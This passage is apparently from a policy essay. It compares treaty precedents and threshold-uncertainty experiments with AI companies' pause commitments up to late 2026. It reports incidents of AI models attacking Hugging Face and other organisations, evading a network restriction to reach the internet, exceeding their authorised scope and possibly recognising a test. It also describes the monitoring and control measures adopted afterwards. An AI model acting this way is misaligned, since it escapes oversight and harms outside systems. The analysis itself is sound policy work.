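Finke nevertheless considers the treaty relatively successful, although several parties broke it in spirit or outright before Japan gave notice that it was leaving. He finds it relevant to AI because it put numerical limits on technology that nobody had yet developed. It also largely stopped battleship construction for more than a decade, which was its main purpose. Exact limits can give governments more time even when people design around them, but this helps only if governments use that time.

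### Agreeing to protect the ozone layer before deciding how

The ozone treaties are the best precedent for campaigners who want a broad commitment on AI first and details later. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, countries agreed to protect the ozone layer and cooperate on research, but they accepted no binding cuts and left the choice of what to restrict to later protocols. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, and to freeze use of three related chemicals called halons.

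These first controls were too weak and the list was too short. Governments later agreed to phase out CFCs completely and added other chemicals. Companies had switched to substitutes, including hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). These still damage ozone, though less than CFCs do, so governments added them to the controls in 1992. Other substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not damage the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. In 2016 the parties agreed to cut HFCs as well, although they were outside the treaty's original goal.

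Parties to the protocol can speed up cuts to a chemical already on the list by a vote that binds all of them, without each country having to ratify the change. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty could likewise use a quick procedure for lowering a computing cap and a slower one for restricting a new kind of research.

The negotiators also had advantages that AI negotiators would lack. A few companies made most CFCs, and they could sell substitutes instead. The ozone layer thinned slowly enough for governments to correct a weak first attempt. Because AI develops much faster, Finke thinks the order should be reversed, with restrictions in force from the beginning and only the conditions for relaxing them left until later.

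### Eighteen years to define "dangerous"

The UN climate convention of 1992 also began with a goal, which was to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but the drafters didn't specify the level. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets for richer countries, still without specifying that level. European ministers had endorsed a limit of 2°C of warming in 1996, but the convention's members as a whole didn't adopt a limit until 2010. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, they promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C.

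More research alone couldn't settle the temperature limit, because people had different things at stake. Warming of 2°C might be tolerable for a rich inland country but disastrous for a low-lying island. A ban on "dangerous" AI would raise the same problem.

Agreeing on a number also didn't settle what each country had to do. 2024 was the first calendar year in which the world's average temperature was more than 1.5°C above its pre-industrial level, but this put no country in breach. Countries write their own climate plans under the Paris Agreement, and Finke notes that by September 2025 only 57 of 194 parties had submitted the plans due that February. The vague aim gave governments a reason to meet every year and publish their emissions, which later agreements depended on, but emissions kept rising for most of that time.

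The ozone and climate treaties both began with a broad goal, so the goal alone doesn't explain why the ozone treaties led to effective controls so much sooner. The cost of compliance probably explains more, since replacing the gas in a refrigerator is much easier than replacing fossil fuels. Only a few companies make frontier AI, as with CFCs, but they have no obvious substitute that would earn as much. Narrow systems for medicine or engineering might replace some of the lost income.

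### What an AI treaty could copy

The chemical weapons treaty offers the most useful design because it joins a broad ban to a list. Under an AI agreement built the same way, inspectors could apply the list, and the ban would still bind a developer who found a method outside it. Scher and colleagues already combine a ban with a list. They could also learn from the argument over novichoks by describing families of restricted training methods, with clear exemptions for harmless ones, instead of naming particular algorithms.

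The general purpose criterion would be harder to copy for AI. Most toxic chemicals have peaceful uses, and inspectors can ask whether the amount fits the stated use. But a developer building a more capable general model for medical research does much the same work as one pursuing superintelligence. Checking amounts could still help when the stated purpose is narrow. A laboratory that claimed to be modelling proteins would struggle to justify a training run a hundred times larger than any protein model has needed.

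Timing is a bigger difficulty. Investigators in Salisbury had two victims and a sample of the poison before anyone had to apply the criterion, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to work before there were any victims. The list would also have to change much faster than the chemical schedules did. Novichoks took 27 months to reach Schedule 1. If governments took as long to lower a computing cap, and efficiency improved threefold a year, developers could by then do about twelve times as much with the same computation. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, they could do almost 180 times as much.

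Inspection also varies a great deal between treaties.

| What the treaty controls | What outsiders can check | How quickly the limit goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled chemicals | The molecule, if they can get a sample | Whenever a chemist makes a new variant |
| Plutonium and uranium | Weight, at declared sites | Slowly, because the physics is fixed |
| Warships | Guns and size from outside, true weight only with access | Over a decade or so |
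| Ozone-depleting gases | Concentrations in the open air | Over years, as companies adopt substitutes |
| Germs | Very little, because vaccine plants use similar equipment | With each advance in biology |
| Training computation | Chips, electricity use and training code | A tenfold loss in roughly seven months to three years |

Ozone-depleting gases are the easiest to check because they eventually escape into the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China using measurements taken in South Korea and Japan, without needing permission to enter a factory. An AI model gives off nothing comparable, and a data centre's power consumption shows only that it is busy.

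Training a frontier model is currently more like enriching uranium than growing a pathogen, because it requires large sites, a great deal of electricity and equipment from a few suppliers. Copying a finished model is more like growing a pathogen, since one stolen copy and ordinary equipment are enough. As algorithms improve, training will also become possible with smaller sites and more ordinary equipment, so nuclear-style inspections will detect less of it.

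## Do parties keep to a limit when nobody knows where the danger begins?

Inspectors have an easier job when each country has its own reasons to stay within a limit. In climate negotiations, according to Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, this should happen when governments know exactly where a catastrophe begins and each would lose far more from the catastrophe than from avoiding it. A government that expects the others to hold back will then want to hold back too. In that case, Barrett writes, "nature herself enforces an agreement". But if a commitment specifies only an outcome to avoid, such as losing control of AI, nobody can say where the danger begins, and governments may have much less reason to comply.

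### Why the last chip matters

Barrett and another economist, Astrid Dannenberg, designed a game that illustrates the problem. Each of ten players has ten poker chips that cost €0.10 each to contribute and ten that cost €1 each. Every contributed chip pays each player €0.05. If the group's total contribution falls short of a threshold, every player loses €15. A chip stands for a cut in emissions in the climate version, and for AI it could stand for a training run that a country gives up.

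Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips. If nine players contribute 15 each, the group has 135, and the tenth can get it to the threshold by contributing 15 as well. If she keeps her last chip, she saves €1 but gives up the €0.05 return on it and loses €15 because the group misses the threshold. She does much better by contributing it, and the same is true of any player when the other nine contribute 15 each.

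If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip contributed after the total has passed 100 reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 return, contributing an expensive chip brings a player €0.20 and costs her €1, so she would rather keep it, even though it would bring the group as a whole €2.

If all ten players contribute all their chips, the catastrophe can't happen and each player ends up with €10. If one player holds back her ten expensive chips, the total is 190 chips and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. On average, she ends up with €18 and the other nine with €8 each. If nobody contributes, they each lose €4, taken from a separate payment of €20.

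Let R be the width of the range in which the threshold might lie, X the loss from missing it, c the cost of an expensive chip and b its return to each player. Contributing the chip pays when

X/R + b ≥ c,

which rearranges to

R ≤ X / (c − b) = 15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8.

Groups should therefore be able to cooperate when the range is 15 chips wide, but should fail when it is 16 wide. They might fail even with a narrow range, because a player who expects the others to contribute nothing can't reach the threshold alone.

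### What players did

Early experiments used a known threshold. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) gave €40 to each member of a group of six. In each of ten rounds, players could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and the group needed to reach €120, an average of €20 each. If it fell short, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing whatever money they had left.

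When the risk of loss was 10%, a player who gave nothing to a failing group could expect to keep €36, so paying €20 to prevent the loss was a bad deal. At 50%, the two choices were equally good. At 90%, she could expect to keep only €4, but only about half the groups reached the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*. Knowing the threshold helps, but groups can still fail even when failure is obviously worse for everyone.

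Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested the prediction about the width of the range. Their 500 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of five treatments. The data for the known threshold and the widest range came from their 2012 experiment. After five practice rounds, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding. The students then played once for real money.

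| Possible thresholds | Average group contribution | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | None | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, where the theory predicted it would. The other six groups in the 145-to-155 treatment still had a 30% to 80% chance of being safe. In the 140-to-160 treatment, no group had any chance, because the highest contribution by a group was 139 chips, one fewer than the lowest possible threshold. With the widest range, one group had a 7% chance.

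As the range widened, the students' average proposal for the group rose from 152 chips to 166, but the average player's contribution fell by half. So counting the signatures on a commitment that names no technical mechanism may be a poor way to judge whether people will keep it.

In earlier research, by contrast, uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference to cooperation. If the same is true of AI, governments could cooperate without knowing how bad a loss of control would be, as long as they knew where the danger began.

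In practice, parties don't even know the range in which the danger begins. *On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds* reports that groups did especially badly when they didn't know how likely each possible threshold was. But the evidence is mixed, and *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites other research that found no significant effect.

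### Replications, and one clear failure

In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), Hurlstone, White and Newell repeated the test with 240 people in Australia, using a ten-round game much like Milinski's. 90% of groups reached $120 when they knew that was the threshold, but only 30% did when the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240.

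The same researchers, Hurlstone, White and Newell, later ran a similar game online with 750 people in groups of five. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* reports that 64% of groups contributed 150 tokens when they knew the threshold was 150, compared with 28% when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Uncertainty did little harm around a lower threshold of 100. Contributions didn't fall significantly, and 80% of groups still reached 100, compared with all of them when the threshold was certain.

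Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, present the most serious challenge to Barrett and Dannenberg's result. They closely copied the original design with students in Vienna and found that uncertainty had no significant effect on contributions or on the chance of success. Their expensive chips cost €0.50 instead of €1, but this raises the limit in the formula only to about 33 chips, so groups facing a range of 100 should still have failed. The Vienna students mostly kept their pledges, and because they had no practice rounds, they hadn't seen other players break theirs. Carlsson and colleagues say they can't fully explain the difference, and the original result now looks less secure than it did in 2014.

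In another version, every player had to reach the threshold individually, so generous players couldn't make up for mean ones. Groups coordinated very well when the threshold was 15 chips each, but almost always failed when it could be anywhere from 10 to 20. Greed doesn't easily explain this, because if everyone else contributed 20, a player's last chip would cost her €0.50 and bring her about €1.40. But the chip would be wasted if even one of the other nine players contributed less, and nobody could be sure that all nine would contribute 20.

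A ban on superintelligence is closer to this version, because one country that builds it could undo the restraint of all the others. Non-binding pledges improved the chance of success, particularly when success depended on every player complying, and players were more likely to keep a promise if others had made similar ones. A public declaration may therefore help a little even without enforcement.

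### Would better warnings help?

Researchers might be able to narrow the range as the danger approaches. In the Australian experiment, Hurlstone and colleagues told some groups halfway through that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Of the groups that had no warning, 30% reached $120, compared with 40% of those given the wider range and 70% of those given the narrower one. With only ten groups in each treatment, neither improvement in the success rate was statistically significant, although the narrower range did significantly raise contributions. Only two of the ten groups given the narrower range contributed $132, the amount that guaranteed safety, at $22 per member.

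In the online game, players also learned from the warning that the danger was closer than they had thought. They contributed more, but at most 36% of groups reached the new expected threshold.

Tests of AI systems are nowhere near precise enough to give such warnings, as METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Climate scientists have had much longer to study their subject, yet Barrett thinks they will never reduce their uncertainty to near zero, according to Climate Central.

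### From students to states

A laboratory game can isolate the effect of uncertainty, because the groups are otherwise the same on average, but it can't show how likely the United States and China are to keep an agreement. The students were anonymous, had equal resources and risked small sums. They couldn't inspect or punish one another, whereas governments can do both and expect to deal with each other for decades. Governments also have to satisfy voters and companies that may want different things.

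People who live with such problems may behave differently from students. In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020) ran a game with 256 Colombian fishers, who on average kept cooperating when they faced thresholds. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that sums of money matching what real countries have at stake are extremely difficult to choose.

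The size of the loss matters a great deal for AI. By the formula above, players facing the 100-to-200 range would have had reason to contribute if they had stood to lose €95 instead of €15. Experimenters can't threaten subjects with a loss comparable to extinction. A government that believed superintelligence would kill everyone might hold back even if it had almost no idea where the danger began, so the experiments may underestimate such a government's restraint.

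These games may give too optimistic a picture of the others, because nobody in them can profit from the catastrophe. But a government might believe that it could control superintelligence and use it to dominate its rivals. It would then hurry to reach the point that the agreement was meant to keep everyone away from.

### Lines that hold because everyone can see them

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when fear of crossing the threshold isn't enough, countries need to create penalties themselves, like the trade restrictions that supported the Montreal Protocol. To use penalties, governments have to agree on what counts as a breach. An exact limit can define a breach even if it has little to do with where the danger starts.

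The American economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why an arbitrary line can work. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Other answers were also sensible, but people chose the ones they expected the other person to think of. Such an answer became known as a focal point.

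Schelling applied the idea to war. Both sides in the Second World War had poison gas but didn't use it on European battlefields. "No gas" was a rule both could recognise without negotiating. If they had allowed some gas, they would have had to agree on how much, where and against whom. And if one army had used even a little, its enemy would have had no obvious point at which to expect it to stop.

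A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on training runs has no special scientific meaning, but if a country conducted a run twice that size, every other government would recognise a breach. Officials could argue for months about whether a new model was dangerously close to superintelligence.

Choosing a conspicuous number isn't enough to make parties keep to it, however. In the 100-to-200 treatment, players most often proposed that the group contribute 200 chips and most often pledged 20 themselves, but only two of the 100 contributed 20. The players were anonymous and played only once, so nobody could punish them for breaking a promise.

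A player who kept her ten expensive chips while the others contributed everything gained €8. A fine of more than €8 would have removed the temptation if she was certain to be caught. If inspectors caught only half of all cheats, the fine would have needed to be more than €16. A clear line makes a breach easier to prove, but someone still has to look for one, for example by monitoring computer chips, and the other countries have to be willing to act.

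People don't always need an obvious number to aim for, either. The students in the 145-to-155 treatment couldn't divide 155 chips equally among ten players, yet they contributed almost exactly the right amount. They had good reason to cooperate, which seems to have mattered more than having a target that divided evenly.

Another weakness of a computing cap as a focal point is that it has to keep falling as algorithms improve. Each time governments lower it, they reopen the argument about where it should be. They could avoid some of this by agreeing in advance on a schedule of cuts, although they might misjudge the rate needed.

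### Stopping early or waiting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that not knowing the threshold is a reason to stop early. A government can't plan to halt just before a point it can't locate, and if crossing that point is fatal, nobody will survive to learn from crossing it. They accept that smaller disasters might come first and alert people, but argue that governments could act on those warnings only if they prepared now. They suggest a very low limit, with monitoring required for anyone who keeps more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024.

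Suppose AI will become uncontrollable at one of the next ten steps in capability, each equally likely. The first step carries a 10% risk. If the first five pass safely, the sixth carries a 20% risk because only five steps remain, but a company that had come this far would probably feel more confident.

If there is an even chance that none of the ten steps is dangerous, the risk of the first step falls to 5%, and the risk of the sixth, after five safe steps, is just under 7%. An official who would stop at anything above 1% has to stop immediately on either assumption. An official who would accept up to 15% could take four steps if she was sure that the danger lay within the ten, and all ten if she thought there was an even chance that none was dangerous.

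Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can rely on stopping at the last safe moment. But their case for stopping today also depends on their belief that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Someone who thinks this unlikely can agree that nobody knows where the threshold is and still want to continue development for a while.

Opponents of an early line also argue that the further a limit is from the danger, the more useful work it forbids and the more a government stands to gain by crossing it. A government that thinks the danger is remote can convince itself that a small breach is harmless. AI companies have already struggled to keep promises of restraint while their rivals pressed ahead.

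The online game gives this objection some support. Even when players knew exactly where the danger began, they were less likely to meet a more demanding limit. Every group succeeded when players had to contribute half of what they had, but only 64% did when they had to contribute three-quarters. An early line would therefore probably need heavier penalties than a late one. But governments would have more time to impose them, because a country that had gone slightly past an early line would probably not have built anything catastrophic yet.

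## What happened when AI companies promised to stop?

Several AI companies have promised in writing to stop work under certain conditions, and some of those conditions have since been met or nearly met. Their record is the closest thing to a real test of a commitment to stop. The test is imperfect because a company can rewrite its own promise, and its rivals carry on when it stops. But the companies had far more at stake than students with poker chips, and they published their promises and much of what they did next.

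Most of these promises are if-then commitments, under which a company must have stricter safeguards in place once a model reaches a given capability. Anthropic (2026) says it chose this form for its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 because it wanted rules for dangers that didn't exist yet but might appear quickly. Language models were then little more than chat programs. Anthropic hoped the rules would push its own staff to build safeguards in time, and that other companies would adopt similar rules. It also hoped that when a model did reach a dangerous level, the evidence would persuade governments to act.

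An if-then commitment becomes expensive only later, when the condition holds and the company has a valuable model half built.

### The Seoul pledge and what companies wrote

In May 2024, sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments, in effect promising to write their own stopping rules. The UK government announced that each would publish a framework explaining how it measured risk and when it would consider a risk intolerable. The companies would set these thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025, with advice from trusted parties such as their home governments. More companies signed later.

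Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published. Six other signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published none. The researchers, all at SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave more credit for a firm promise than for a statement that the company "may consider" something.

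Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The criteria were deliberately demanding, but a company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better by copying the others.

Stelling and colleagues think a company's framework should state how strong its safeguards must be at each level of danger, and commit the company to pausing if it can't meet that requirement. Most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and it wasn't clear who had the final say. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

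The scores describe documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework. SaferAI also helped G42, which came third, write its framework. But the wording of a promise to stop matters a great deal, because outsiders have little else to hold a company to.

A company can also remove a trigger before it applies. xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework and took them out of the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

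Some governments now attach legal consequences to these documents. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The threat of a fine makes a promise more credible but also gives companies a reason to promise less.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", with stricter levels for more capable models. PC Gamer quotes the original text, which "implicitly" required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that the commitment covered deployment as well as development.

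The company described the early levels in detail but left the fourth level and above largely undefined, and planned to fill them in as it learned more. It had therefore promised to stop if it lacked safeguards that it hadn't yet described.

Anthropic loosened parts of the policy well before it dropped the pause. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason for each change:

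- In October 2024, the company decided that a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own, at the level it had first chosen, would lead to more testing instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards. It now thought that level less dangerous than it had feared.
- In March 2025, it gave up a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it was developing models at the level below. It said that capabilities don't naturally come in such neat groups.
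- In May 2025, the month when it first activated its third level of safeguards, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that level had to withstand. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risk.

Each change may have been reasonable, but the promise to pause was only as strong as the tests and safeguards it referred to.

Version 3.0 ended the general promise in February 2026. Semafor describes the old rule as a "binary trigger", under which training would stop at a threshold unless the company could be certain the AI would be safe. Under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic promises to delay in only two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress.

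In one situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level has good safety measures, and it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor lacks good safety measures, which may well be the most dangerous case. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't promise to.

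Anthropic has also revised its definition of a highly capable model twice since February. In July it decided that the test based on the pace of progress would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much. The company admits that this threshold, meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, has been difficult to define in practice.

### Were Anthropic's reasons good enough?

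One of Anthropic's three main reasons for the change is that its thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected. By early 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it couldn't use such uncertain evidence to convince anyone else.

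The other reasons are that governments had moved slowly on safety and become more interested in competition and growth, and that one company might not be able to build the highest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that security capable of stopping the most skilled state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

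Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Arithmetic gives this some support, because the risk needed to justify a pause with only a one in twenty chance of helping is twenty times higher than for a pause that is certain to help.

The argument is weaker when the danger comes from the company's own model. If an AI system might escape from Anthropic's laboratory, Anthropic can prevent that escape by not building the system, whatever other companies do. A rival might cause a similar disaster later, but it might also take longer to build such a system, or have better luck with it.

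Mowshowitz reports in his reply, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything and wonder why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep.

Anthropic had always described the policy as open to revision, so it had the right to change it. It could instead have defined the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, which outsiders would have found much harder to notice. Anthropic deserves some credit for rejecting that option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose.

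But competition was a foreseeable problem in 2023. A promise to stop matters most when stopping is hard, and rivals' progress is a large part of what makes it hard. Anthropic also writes that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful companies pressed ahead, so it gave up the promise before finding out whether it could keep it. According to Semafor, one of its board members wrote that the new policy avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, though, Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would change his mind when he heard the Sirens.

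The policy did lead Anthropic to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks. The if-then structure seems to have worked fairly well where the required safeguard was practical. Anthropic withdrew it before anyone could see how it would work where the only way to comply was to stop.

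### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An earlier version ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025), but OpenAI dropped the medium category in April 2025. It can now release a High model once it judges the safeguards sufficient. At the Critical level, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

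A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI left itself a lot of discretion over the halt. When it wrote the rule, it had not yet specified the Critical standard, and it didn't make clear whether the halt would apply to one model or to everything it was developing. On a literal reading, the halt ends when OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards, although another part of the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. The framework also allows OpenAI to sell a Critical model if it builds good enough protections.

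OpenAI also included a clause that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously, conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly, and it must remain more protective than the other developer. This exception is narrower than the one Anthropic later adopted, because OpenAI would still need some safeguards in a race against a careless competitor.

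### Did it keep the promise?

The dispute began in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. At the time, OpenAI had not classified any model as Critical. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that several experts thought the models had already reached that level. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have suitable safeguards before continuing. OpenAI didn't answer directly, but called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report.

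Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, thought a plain reading of the rule put the models at Critical. But he saw how OpenAI might disagree, because the rule refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the attack may not have involved the most serious kind. That argument addresses only one of the two conditions, either of which is enough for Critical. To show that the other wasn't met, OpenAI would have to argue that the target wasn't well defended, the strategy wasn't new, or the models had received more than a general goal.

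In August, OpenAI said it had assessed its previous models at High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Whether the rule required an automatic halt in July therefore depends on who has the authority to interpret it.

The position was clearer with Astra, a later model that wasn't involved in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused the Astra work that didn't yet meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. On 18 August, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that many Astra workloads were still paused, while some training and evaluation met the requirements.

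In *Path to Astra* (2026), announced on 1 September, OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It began releasing the model that week as GPT-6 Astra, and at first restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI's own tests showed improvement. In a set of attempts to get round the models' restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Other protections would still have to catch the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse. In a simulation based on the July incident, with the normal protections off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This second result is encouraging, though Astra may have recognised the test.

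OpenAI can reasonably argue that it complied. The rule required a halt only until the company had specified suitable safeguards, and it considered them ready by the time it declared Astra Critical, so on this reading the mandatory halt ended as soon as it began. But the company had known for 25 days that Astra might be Critical, and it continued some development during that time while still working out the new requirements. Someone who thinks the halt should start when a developer can no longer rule out the danger would conclude that OpenAI kept only part of the promise.

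The text supports OpenAI's reading slightly better, because the halt applies to a model that *is* Critical, while a model only forecast to become Critical needs extra safeguards. Outsiders can't confirm that the company complied even under this reading, because OpenAI itself decided when Astra crossed the threshold, what the Critical standard was and whether its safeguards met it.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it did not meet that expectation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 definition. The update was probably meant to settle what a Critical standard involved before anyone had a commercial reason to set it low.

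### What actually stopped work in 2026

AI companies stopped a good deal of work in 2026, but little of it because of their written promises. Several of the pauses involved reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| What stopped | For how long | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Resumed gradually under new controls | The July incident |
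| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The July incident, and early evidence about Astra |
| Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements | From 7 August, with a staggered restart | The Critical threshold |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | A judgement that it needed better security and more evidence of alignment |
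| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training | Several weeks, for the training | Apparently a judgement after incidents |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | An incident on 20 September |
| The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Internal safety tests |

Only the third of these pauses follows at all closely from a written capability threshold, and OpenAI paused before deciding that the model had crossed it. Anthropic described its pauses in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a month after disclosing that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Its policy promises a delay in two situations, neither of which involves a security incident, so Anthropic seems to have paused because its managers thought it should.

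The September stop was also a reaction to an incident. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got round a network restriction and gained limited access to the internet, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI at least made that decision before release, but based it on a test of the model's behaviour, whereas the Critical threshold concerns what a model is able to do.

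This record is good evidence that companies can stop expensive work quickly when they are alarmed enough. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused great cost and delay to its research. Companies can therefore pause for a few weeks despite competition, contrary to the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. We can learn much less from the record about whether a company would stop for years, or before anything had gone wrong.

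Most of these stops depended on an incident that people noticed and survived. A commitment about superintelligence might have to work without one.

The written thresholds may still have helped indirectly. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, it extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. OpenAI also says its framework guided similar preparations for biological risks in 2025. So far, such thresholds have led companies to add precautions more than to halt.

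### New rules after the incidents

OpenAI has since written a much more exact stopping rule for individual pieces of work. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Uncertainty therefore leads to a stop, the reverse of what happened when critics asked about the Critical level in July. The rule is easier to follow because it stops one activity instead of the company's main product. The monitoring still requires a lot of computation, roughly 20% of the amount used to run the monitored models.

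The company also built a "control room" that can cut off further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to ITHome. This gives the company some of the technical means it would need for a longer stop, but doesn't establish when anyone would order one.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes protections for each stage from training to release. ITHome reports that these include safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and that OpenAI expects them to slow its releases.

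Later that month, OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new capability threshold, starting with proof that they can monitor a system's behaviour well enough. It also wants to limit how much more intelligent than people AI may become, and developers could raise that limit as safety improves. OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than risk losing control of the future, and asks other leading laboratories to accept the same principle.

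OpenAI suggests measuring models with a combination of perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and other tests. It calls perplexity the nearest thing to an IQ score for models. But it accepts that no intelligence score can guarantee that people will be able to control a system, so perplexity would be another imperfect proxy.

OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't suffer commercially. Anthropic gave much the same reason for ending its promise to pause. Both companies now present a serious stop as something the industry has to do together, and neither has promised to stop alone if the others refuse.

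### Conditions people would once have set

Some people believe the conditions for a stop have already been met, and that companies did not stop only because nobody had written the conditions down early enough. They propose "retroactive if-then commitments", in which a developer imagines what a careful person would have demanded several years ago and acts as if it had promised that.

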